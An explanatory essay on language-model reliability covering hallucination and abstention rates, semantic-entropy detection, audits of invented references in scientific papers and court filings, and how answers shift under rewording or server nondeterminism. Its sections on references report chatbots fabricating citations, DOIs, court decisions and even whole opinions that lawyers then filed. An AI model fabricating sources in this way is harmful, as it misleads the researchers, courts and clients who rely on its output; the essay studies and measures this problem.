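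The rate can also rise when a model makes no additional false statements. A model that fails on 50 of 100 questions, giving 10 wrong answers and abstaining on 40, has a rate of 20%. If a new version correctly answers 25 of the questions on which the old one abstained and is otherwise unchanged, it fails on only 25 questions but still gives 10 wrong answers, so its rate is 40%. The rise from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore doesn't establish that the newer model makes more false statements. Comparisons are safest between models of similar accuracy, or when accuracy is reported alongside the rate.

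The longer trend at OpenAI is clearer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra on the earlier version of the test, while accuracy rose modestly. A change in the denominator can't explain a fall that large. The October revision of the test dropped questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones. Models scored about 2 points lower on it on average, so the revision explains little of the difference between models.

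These numbers confirm the theory's claim that guessing is not a fixed property of language models, because Argon almost never guesses and still answers nearly half of a hard test correctly. They somewhat weaken its claim that benchmarks sustain guessing. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI compete on much the same leaderboards, yet their models had guessing rates between 4% and 59% in the same autumn. Marking that favours guesses may push all three developers towards models that guess, but they evidently have a good deal of freedom over how much their models do so.

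A model's ability to recall facts seems to be separate from its ability to detect when it lacks them. Jackson and colleagues found that among models with published weights, larger ones answered more questions correctly but did not reliably have lower hallucination rates. When the test launched, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5.

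The test is limited because all its questions are in English, GPT-5 wrote and filtered the original set, and the models are not allowed to look anything up. A chat model with a search engine will be wrong less often on such questions.

### Catching a guess by asking again

Users can sometimes detect a guess without knowing the right answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same man when asked three times, so anyone who repeated the question would have learned not to trust its answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues published in Nature in 2024, presents a way to measure this kind of inconsistency.

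The method begins by asking the model the same question several times, say ten, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary. A second language model then groups the answers by meaning, because counting different strings would overstate the disagreement. For example, "2009", "In 2009" and "The clinic opened in 2009" are different strings that give the same answer. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "He was born in October" entails "He was born in autumn", but not the other way round, so these go into different groups.

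The last step computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If all ten answers mean the same thing, they form one group and H is 0. If nine agree and one differs, H is 0.33. An even split between two meanings gives 0.69. Ten different meanings give ln 10, or 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples. The user, or the software around the model, picks a cut-off and withholds or flags any answer when H is above it. In effect, this adds abstention from outside the model, without retraining it.

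Researchers judge such a detector by how reliably it scores wrong answers higher than right ones. Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on several sets of questions and several families of models. It did clearly better than chance and better than the simpler measures they compared it with, including entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. It was still well short of perfect, so it is useful as a warning but can't guarantee that an answer is right. The models they tested are now several generations old, and researchers need to measure separately how much each current chat model's answers still vary when it is guessing.

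Kalai and Vempala list work that detects hallucinations from a model's internal state, its token probabilities or its answers to additional questions. They see no conflict between this work and their theorem, since a model whose goal is to predict text would invent facts even if it had excellent information about its own uncertainty.

Sampling ten answers requires ten runs of the model, plus the computation to compare them. If the software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, ten answers that all differ require 45 comparisons, each in two directions. This extra computation is small for a medical question but large for a chat service with millions of users.

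The more serious weakness is that a misconception the model repeats every time gets an entropy of 0, the same as a well-known truth. Whether an error varies or repeats depends largely on its source. When an arbitrary fact was missing from the training data, the model gives many dates or names similar probabilities, so its guesses tend to differ. But a falsehood that appeared many times in the data becomes much more probable than any other answer. Semantic entropy is therefore best at catching the errors that Kalai and Vempala's theorem predicts, and worst at catching those that the theorem excludes by assuming perfect data. Post-training could make errors about missing facts harder to catch too, if it teaches a model to repeat a single guess.

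High entropy can also be mistaken for error. A request such as "Name a town in Yorkshire" has many right answers, so a model that gives ten different ones has an entropy of 2.30 without making an error.

Both mistakes matter when a model plays a person. The invented nurse Anna Reid might name six different training cities in ten separate conversations, which gives high entropy, but none of the answers is wrong because she has no real training city. If the model answers "Leeds" all ten times for the real nurse who trained in Cardiff, the entropy is 0 and every answer is false.

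## Invented references in papers and court filings

A reference to a paper or a court case is easier to check than most of what a chat model writes, because the cited work either exists or doesn't. Researchers have therefore been able to track invented references in chat models from 2023 to late 2026. A model that writes references does the work of a research assistant or a legal clerk, who is expected at a minimum to cite real sources.

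Most invented references look plausible. Models often build them from pieces of genuine ones. Joe Shockman, head of the company Grounded AI, calls these "Frankenstein" citations, according to a Nature report quoted in Longreads (2026). Sometimes every part is made up. Models also attach invented DOIs, the permanent identifiers of online papers, to otherwise genuine references.

Missing facts may explain only some of this, since Kalai and Vempala's theorem gives no statistical reason for inventing the titles of published articles. The request may also contribute, because a model asked for ten papers on a topic may invent six if it can recall only four. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, write 36 academic-style documents, and checked the references against three databases.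 Documents written under stricter citation demands had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without such demands more often contained unsupported claims. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but this is the pattern one would expect if models invent references to meet a quota.

### A finding from 2023, tested again

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. With GPT-3.5, 55% of the citations were fake. The study also tested GPT-4, which people could use in the same year. Its rate was 18%, about a third as high, according to a 2026 review of research on citations by the company IntuitionLabs.

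In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to newer models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a citation, but some other models still fabricated them. Turner (2026), in a commentary also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets their results to mean that the best current models have a fabrication rate at or close to zero.

This was one of 50 widely cited findings about language models that Queen and Zou tested again. They used 20 models of various sizes from eight developers, some with published weights and some without, all released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they ran the same test on these models and fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with a model's release date. They then compared the line's value on 30 September 2026 with the effect in the original paper. A relative effect of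 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it has gone. They call a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remains.

| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Fabricating citations, miscounting letters, overlooking facts in the middle of long texts |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Hallucinations in niche domains, invented software packages |
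| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly matters of preference and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Models favouring their own output when they act as judges |

A finding can count as "expired" before the problem is solved. If the effect here is simply the share of fake citations, the finding would expire even with the trend line at 11% (a fifth of 55%), or about one invented reference in every nine. The two named models do much better than that, but the label alone doesn't show that. As Queen and Zou point out, a finding can also expire while the effect stays strong in individual models, because the label depends on the trend line through all of them.

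The 44% figure covers only these 50 findings and may be too high for published findings in general. Developers read widely cited papers and have good reason to fix well-known failures, so obscure weaknesses could last longer. The prompts for the citation test had also been public for three years, which gave developers time to train against them, deliberately or not.

Hallucinations that have weakened but not disappeared may matter more to a working researcher. Queen and Zou include those in niche domains in this group, which fits the theory that models guess most where the training text seldom repeats a fact. A new model asked for the main papers on a popular subject will probably give real ones, but the risk of invented papers is higher for a neglected subject. Programmers face the same problem with invented software packages, because a line of code that loads a package is a kind of reference.

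### An audit of 111 million references

Invented references in published papers were becoming more common while the models were improving. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations entered four large collections in 2025 alone. Three of the collections hold preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical papers, and the study used a 10% sample of its recent ones.

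They looked only for references whose titles do not exist. Their software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in a combined index of two large scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences in spelling. This matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were real non-academic sources, such as news articles, or titles that the software had cut off in the wrong place. A language model, GPT-4o mini, removed references that were unlikely to be academic, which left 2.33% unmatched. Extracting the titles again and repeating the search reduced this to 1.54%. Finally, the researchers looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar and accepted those that had a clear record there or that several papers consistently cited.

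Some of the references that are still unmatched are real. Obscure journals are missing from every index, and authors made mistakes in references long before ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate the overall share of hallucinated references, without identifying which ones are hallucinated. They measure the share that was unmatched before late 2022, which was fairly stable, and count only the excess above that level. As a hypothetical example, if 0.5% of references were unmatched in 2021 and 0.9% in 2025, the hallucinated share in 2025 would be 0.4%.

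| Collection | References examined | Hallucinated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The total for 2025 is approximate. The data end in August, and the figure assumes that the trends continued until December. Almost two thirds of the August estimate comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers evidently scaled up from their sample.

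The method also attributes the whole excess to language models, so anything else that made references harder to match after 2022, such as more output from businesses that sell fake papers, would inflate the estimate. To address this, Zhao and colleagues compared subfields of arXiv and found that the hallucination rate was higher where abstracts bore more signs of AI-assisted writing, with a correlation of 0.44. They found the same pattern across individual papers. This is decent evidence that language models are a main cause, though a correlation of that size is compatible with other causes too.

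Other features of the method lower the estimate. It doesn't count real papers cited for claims they don't make, which Zhao and colleagues consider the more common problem. It can also miss an invented reference that several papers cite, because the title may pass the Google Scholar check.

A second audit found far fewer fakes. *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, from CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, describes a study that classed 4,046 of 97.1 million references as fabricated. These appeared in 2,810 papers. The rate is about 1 in 24,000, compared with roughly 1 in 370 in Zhao and colleagues' sample of biomedical papers for August 2025. The first figure is a count of individual fakes, while the second is a statistical excess in a month when the rate was high. The choice of month alone is hard to accept as an explanation for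 a gap of more than sixtyfold. Both groups found a rising rate, so the growth is much better established than the total.

### Why better models and more fakes can coexist

The two studies cover different periods. The latest papers Zhao and colleagues examined date from August 2025, and their authors may have collected references months earlier, especially for peer-reviewed journal articles. Queen and Zou's trend line ends more than a year later, and the two recent models they name were not available to anyone writing those papers. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models fabricated between 19.9% and 91.4% of their references. Even at the lowest rate, about one in five references would be fake if authors copied the output.

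People also don't always use the best model. A free or older one may be the default in a student's browser or writing program, and some of the models in Queen and Zou's panel still fabricate references.

The share of fakes among the references a model generates differs from the share among all published references. If models supplied a fifth of the references in new papers and invented 1% of those, and nobody checked, 0.2% of all references in those papers would be fake, which is about the rate on bioRxiv. A model with that 1% rate would look almost perfect in a test that asked it for a few short reviews. Zhao and colleagues' figures imply that around 3 million references a month enter PubMed Central, so even if only 0.1% were fake, that would add 3,000 fakes a month.

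The increase in invented references was steepest from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the arrival of AI search and research assistants that gather citations automatically. If they are right, a tool that fabricates references less often than its predecessor can still add more fakes to the literature, because people ask it for many more references.

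Moderation and peer review miss most invented references. Zhao and colleagues studied 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found a hallucination rate of 2.2% by August 2025, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. The moderators weren't auditing reference lists, but manuscripts with careless references seem to have other faults that moderators notice. An estimated 78.8% of the non-existent citations still got through moderation. Peer review caught an even smaller share. When the researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

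Penalties and better tools may reduce the number of invented references. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore, reports that arXiv will impose a one-year ban on authors who submit papers with obvious unchecked AI output, such as invented references. Tay also tested 100 references from academic search tools such as Elicit, Consensus and Undermind, and concludes that these tools almost never invent one. They retrieve real papers and use ordinary code, rather than the model, to check each citation. They still get small details wrong and cite real papers that don't support the claim. We won't know whether invented references in new papers have begun to decline until someone repeats the audit on papers written with the models of late 2026.

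### Invented cases in court

The first well-known court case came months after ChatGPT's release. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a man sued the airline Avianca over a personal injury, and his lawyers had to answer a motion to dismiss. They used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, records that their submission cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. The fake decisions contained invented quotations and further citations.

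When the court and Avianca's lawyers questioned the cases, the plaintiff's lawyers at first stood by them and submitted purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Because the copies came from the same program as the citations, they were not independent evidence that the cases existed. On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, and he gave heavy weight to their refusal to correct the record promptly.

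Similar cases came before *Mata*. In April 2023 an electoral court fined a Brazilian lawyer over a filing co-written with ChatGPT, according to Charlotin's database. In May 2023 an appeal court in Western Australia dismissed an appeal by a self-represented man who had cited fictitious authorities, perhaps with the help of a chatbot.

The list has grown quickly since. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases in 12 countries in about May 2025. The database listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. The company Vaquill AI found 2,184 cases there as of 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States, an average of five additions a day since May. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson find in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that the number is rising both for lawyers and for people who represent themselves.

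Charlotin includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions for cases where AI use remained an allegation. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) includes suspected as well as confirmed British cases, and reached 100 in October 2026. Neither list gives a rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written research without errors, or with errors that the court missed. Courts have become more alert to the problem, and Charlotin has built a tool that finds fake references automatically. Some additions may be older decisions that took time to come to light. The growth does show that lawyers and litigants keep filing citations they haven't checked, but we can't infer from it whether current models invent more cases than the models of 2023. Queen and Zou's results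 suggest that the best current models invent far fewer.

Specialist legal tools search real case law before they answer, as Tay's academic tools search real papers, but they have not been as reliable. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Some of these hallucinations may be misstatements of what a real case decided rather than invented cases. Misstatements are harder to catch, because a search for the case's name will succeed. The library also points to a change in one US state's court rules that requires verification that the authorities in a filing exist and that the citations are accurate.

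Courts have one advantage over journals in catching invented references, because a lawyer's opponent stands to gain by looking up every case cited, an incentive that peer reviewers lack.

### Why readers miss the errors

In most affected papers, nearly all the references are real. Zhao and colleagues found that the growth came mainly from papers in which no more than a tenth of the references were unmatched, although they had expected a few manuscripts full of fakes. Spot checks can therefore easily miss the fakes. If 2 of a paper's 40 references are fake and a reviewer looks up 5 at random, the reviewer has a 24% chance of finding at least one fake.

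The names can also reassure readers who know the field, because they see a familiar name beside a plausible title. Zhao and colleagues found that when an invented title carried a real researcher's name, that researcher had on average 68.8% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. Authors who let invented references through also tend to be those least able to recognise them. On arXiv, they had published 62.1% fewer earlier papers than similar authors without such references, and small teams had higher rates of invented references than large ones.

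A chatbot's conversational style can make an invented reference easier to believe. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State. They found that people were more likely to believe misinformation from a more conversational chatbot, even when the information was, in their words, "ridiculously wrong". People usually hold a machine's lack of human intuition against it, but a conversational manner weakened that reservation. Sundar adds that an answer tailored to the user's exact question feels made for that person. The experiment concerned misinformation in general, but a reference generated to fit a sentence that needs one has the same appeal.

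Liao and Sundar also found that verification tools can make users more sceptical. The obvious tool for checking references is a search engine, but search engines are becoming less dependable. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar has a growing number of entries for works that no one can trace, listed only because other papers cite them. An invented title may now appear in a search, so it is safer to open the paper itself.

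## The same question asked in different words

People usually ask a chat model a question only once, so they never see how it would have answered other wordings. This makes inconsistent answers harder to notice than a suspicious reference, which anyone can look up. Researchers have been collecting answers to reworded questions since at least 2021. With careful marking, rewording a whole test changes a model's average score only a little, but it changes the answers to many individual questions.

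### From paraphrased facts to punctuation

Before chat models, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested models that fill in a blank in a sentence, using 328 paraphrases that covered 38 kinds of fact. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022), which used the same method, gives "[X] was born in [Y]" and "[X] is originally from [Y]" as an example of two matching templates. The experimenter replaces X with a person's name, has the model fill in Y, and counts how often it gives the same place for both templates. The test covers only facts with one correct answer, and the model has to choose from a fixed list, as *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains. Elazar and colleagues found poor paraphrase consistency in every model they tried,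 though it varied widely between kinds of fact.

These two templates do not always mean the same thing. A woman who was born in Leeds and moved to Cardiff as a baby might be "originally from" Cardiff. If a model playing her gave Leeds as her birthplace and Cardiff as where she is originally from, both answers would be correct, but the test would count them as inconsistent.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by changing only the layout. Their prompts contained an instruction, a few solved examples and a new question, with labels such as "Passage:" and "Answer:". They varied the labels' capitalization, the punctuation after them, the spacing between the parts and the numbering of the options. For each of 53 tasks, they tried ten layouts and calculated the spread, the accuracy with the best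 layout minus the accuracy with the worst.

The median spread across models and tasks was 7.5 percentage points. The largest, which people often quote, was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.

No layout was best for every model, so the ranking of models can depend on the layout used. If either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points on a task, there was a 14% chance that the loser would win by at least two points with another layout.

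### Wrong answers or wrong marking?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that much of this sensitivity came from how the answers were scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates per benchmark. The templates changed the instructions and the answer format but not the questions. For example, they put sentences such as "Channel your inner detective" before one set of factual questions.

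The usual marking software for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options and treats the most probable one as the answer, without checking a written reply. One of the twelve templates asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option B". A model that follows this instruction will begin with "I", so comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D at that point may reveal little about which option the model would have named. Software that marks free text has a similar weakness. One common method counts the words that an answer shares with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the reference answer is "50 years".

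Hua and colleagues instead gave another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the correct answer and the reply, and had it judge whether the reply matched. The difference was large for Gemma-2, a small Google model, on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge. With the usual marking, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With Gemini marking, the standard deviation was 0.005, or half a percentage point. Rankings also became more consistent among the four models with published weights. The average correlation between the rankings from any two templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

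A lenient marker could produce steady scores by accepting everything, so Hua and colleagues checked Gemini's work. Three students, who did not know what the research was about, marked 3,600 of the replies, and their majority verdicts mostly agreed with Gemini's. The usual marking software for the MATH benchmark, which can recognise equal expressions written differently, produced rankings almost as stable as Gemini's. Stable rankings therefore seem to depend on good marking, whether or not a language model does it.

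This weakens the earlier findings but does not refute them. Sclar and colleagues marked answers by comparing option probabilities or by matching the start of the reply, and Hua and colleagues criticise both kinds of marking. When Hua and colleagues tested an older chat model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, better marking cut the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.02. It also raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%, so the old method had been missing many right answers. But they did not rerun the layouts that produced the 76-point spread. Those prompts also included solved examples that showed the model what form of answer to give, which should have prevented some of the mismatches. Marking probably explains part of the 76-point spread, but nobody has measured how much.

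### What an average hides

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. Someone rewords all the questions, and 5 of the right answers become wrong while 5 of the wrong ones become right. Accuracy is still 60%, although 10 answers have changed.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses several measures to detect such changes. Each reply gets a label, such as "correct" or "incorrect", and the measures compare the labels across different wordings of a question. The majority label is the one that occurs most often among the paraphrases. The example has only one paraphrase per question, so that paraphrase's label counts as the majority.

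| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch rate | Questions where the original wording's label differs from the majority label | 10% |
| Flip rate, right to wrong | Right answers to the original wording that the majority label overturns | 5 of 60, or 8.3% |
| Flip rate, wrong to right | Wrong answers to the original wording that the majority label corrects | 5 of 40, or 12.5% |
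| Conflict rate | Questions that receive at least two different labels | 10% |
| Right on any wording | Questions with at least one right answer | 65% |
| Right on every wording | Questions with only right answers | 55% |

(Faghih and colleagues call the conflict rate "non-determinism".)

The same thing happened in the experiment by Hua and colleagues, where the students marked replies to 300 questions, 50 from each benchmark. For only 73% of these questions were the replies all correct or all wrong across the twelve templates. The figure was 88% for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 52% for GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

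On ARC-Challenge it was 86% for Gemma-2, whose accuracy there had a standard deviation of only 0.005. A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the template decides 140 by coin toss and the rest never change. The lucky and unlucky tosses nearly cancel out, so the number of right answers varies with a standard deviation of √(140 × 0.25), or about 6. As a share of 1,000 questions that is 0.006, close to the measured value.

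Hua and colleagues describe the rate of perfect agreement as "notably high". It is high enough for ranking models but less reassuring for a user with a single question, because on more than a quarter of the questions, the phrasing of the instructions affected whether the model answered correctly.

### Testing with checked paraphrases

Faghih and colleagues reworded questions from four benchmarks: SimpleQA, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following hints such as reordering the clauses or adopting a casual tone. The researchers discarded any paraphrase that shared at least 80% of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked that each remaining paraphrase asked for the same information, and a second model checked that the original and the paraphrase entailed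 each other, the same condition semantic entropy uses to group answers.

Thirteen models answered every version at temperature zero or its equivalent, so that random sampling would not add variation. Rigid marking cannot explain the results, because several model judges had to agree on each label for the factual questions, and for mathematics the software treated equal numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer.

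Average accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5 points when the wording changed, and never by more than 7.3. But the mismatch rate reached 23%, and up to 47% of the sets of wordings received conflicting labels. Both of these highest rates came from small Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). GPT-4.1, the strongest model overall, was steadier, especially in mathematics.

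| GPT-4.1 | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority label | Mismatch rate | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.9% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

On SimpleQA, accuracy changed by a tenth of a point, but about one in seven answers changed label. GPT-4.1 answered 49% of the questions correctly on at least one wording and 25% on every wording. Its ordinary score of 38% is about midway between the two.

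Both studies tested GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA. The students found that for 12% of 50 questions, the model's answers changed between right and not right across the twelve templates. In Faghih and colleagues' data, the model was right on at least one wording of 22.5% of the questions and on every wording of 8.4%, so its answers changed between right and not right for about 14%. The results are close, even though the samples and the kinds of rewording were different. The papers seem to disagree mostly because one emphasises averages and the other emphasises individual questions.

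Multiple-choice tests show changes of a similar size. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks. They kept the instructions and the order of the options fixed. On average, a model's choice changed with the wording for 15% to 30% of the questions. Most models' scores fell, but their ranking hardly changed.

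### Wrong answers, abstentions and faulty paraphrases

Faghih and colleagues labelled answers to factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Their headline flip rates count changes from correct to not attempted as well as from correct to incorrect. A label can also change without either answer being correct.

Flips into or out of a right answer account for nearly 9 points of GPT-4.1's 13.9% mismatch rate on SimpleQA. The model lost 11.3% of its right answers (4.3% of all questions) and gained right answers on 7.2% of the other questions (4.4% of all questions). The remaining 5 points come from questions where one label was a wrong answer and the other an abstention.

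For weak models, nearly all the conflict can be between false answers and abstentions. Qwen 3 1.7B had conflicting labels on 47% of the SimpleQA questions, but it was right on any wording for only 2.4% of them. In almost every conflict, it answered one wording falsely and abstained on another. This is still a serious inconsistency, since only one of two users asking the same question gets a hallucination, but it doesn't mean that the model knew the answer and failed to give it under another wording. The conflict rate was just as high for Qwen 3 0.6B on GSM8K, where answers were labeled only right or wrong, so every conflict included a right answer.

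Some of the measured inconsistency also comes from bad paraphrases. Human checkers agreed with the filters on 98% of the TruthfulQA paraphrases but on only 92.4% of those for GSM8K, where a small change in wording can change the problem. Faghih and colleagues therefore repeated the GSM8K analysis with GPT-5 as an additional checker. They conclude that stricter filtering leaves the pattern intact. This is true of the small models, such as Qwen 3 0.6B, whose mismatch rate was 17.7% before and 18.8% after. But GPT-4.1's rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell by about half, from 2.7% to 1.4%. Much of the strong models' apparent inconsistency on mathematics therefore probably came from correct answers to changed questions.

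Faulty paraphrases especially affect the conflict rate, because one is enough to create a conflict. GSM8K questions had 8.4 paraphrases on average. If 7.6% of the paraphrases were faulty and evenly spread, about half of the questions would have at least one. The share of questions answered correctly on every wording has the same weakness, and for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K the paper gives it as 70.0% in one place and 87.2% in another. The mismatch rate is more reliable for mathematics, since a single bad paraphrase seldom changes the majority answer.

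Other studies checked their paraphrases less thoroughly. Lunardi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragments naturally. In HellaSwag, one of their benchmarks, the model must choose the right ending to an unfinished passage, so finishing the passage could change the task. They tested the paraphrases indirectly and left manual checks for later. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two small models lost 6 to 10 points on reworded science questions, but on inspection, some paraphrases had added or omitted information. A drop in average accuracy may therefore reflect flaws in the paraphrases as well as the model's response to new wording.

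A lower score on reworded questions can also mean that a model has memorised the originals. Lunardi and colleagues suggest this because drops in score were somewhat more common on older benchmarks, which are more likely to be in the training data. With only six benchmarks, the trend was not statistically significant. Faghih and colleagues point out that memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, because the models failed many questions in their published wording but answered a paraphrase correctly.

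### Which models are steadier

Within the Qwen 3 family, Faghih and colleagues found that larger models were generally more consistent. Models that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering were also more consistent on average across the four benchmarks, but with an important exception.

| Qwen 3 32B, mismatch rate | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 6.2% | 2.1% |
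| GSM8K | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 13.7% | 9.5% |
| SimpleQA | 15.0% | 20.5% |

Reasoning helps when the question contains the information the model needs, because different wordings can lead to the same calculation. Reasoning cannot supply a missing fact. On SimpleQA the model was right only about 4% of the time with or without reasoning, so its answers there mostly changed between wrong answers and abstentions.

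The relationship between consistency and accuracy also depends on model size. Among the models with up to 15 billion parameters that Lunardi and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.51. Among larger models, the correlation was positive, at 0.79. The weakest models they tested have nearly identical scores on every benchmark, all close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Such scores would result if all of these models gave the same option number for every question.

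The percentages are already dated, because the newest OpenAI model among the 13 is GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and GPT-6. The Qwen 3 results suggest that stronger reasoning models should now give very consistent answers to problems like those in GSM8K. This may not hold for obscure facts, because a change of wording can easily turn one guess into another, and GPT-6.2 Astra still guesses often on AA-Omniscience. Only testing that model directly would show how often its guesses change with the wording.

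### Identical prompts, different answers

A model can change its answer even when the wording of the question stays the same. On most commercial services, the same prompt can produce different text even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation to rounding and to how busy the server is.

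Computer chips store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect a sum. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits of each number. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. A language model does an enormous number of these additions for every token.

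A server processes requests from many users in a batch. To keep the chip busy, the software divides long sums differently for large and small batches, which changes the order of the additions. The same batch gives the same result every time, but a user can't control how many other people are sending requests. The resulting differences in the sums are tiny and usually have no effect. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks first, and the answers may differ from that point on.

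Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen 3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct because Queens is part of New York City, so answers can differ in wording without disagreeing on facts.

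The laboratory then rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown, about 34% on average, from using the method in SGLang, a program for running language models. SGLang can also repeat an answer at higher temperatures if the user supplies the same random seed.

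Repeatable software makes experiments easier to check, but it doesn't make answers more consistent across paraphrases. The paraphrase studies also fail to account for variation between identical runs. Faghih and colleagues attribute all the variation they measured to the wording, but they reached the GPT models through OpenAI's servers and report no test of how often the label changed when they repeated an identical prompt. Sending the original wording several times would have provided a baseline. The effect is probably small for SimpleQA, where a few words settle the answer, but a long mathematical solution has many more points at which a near-tie can go the other way.

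### Having the model rephrase the question

Models often answer one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly, so asking in several wordings might work better than asking in one. Faghih and colleagues treat a right answer to any wording as evidence of "latent knowledge" that the model fails to retrieve reliably. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when there are thousands of possible answers. But a model that has narrowed the answer down to ten candidates has a 10% chance of guessing right each time. With nine wordings and independent guesses, it would be right at least once on 61% of such questions. Some of the apparent latent knowledge may therefore be luck. A user who doesn't know the answer also can't tell which wording produced the right one.

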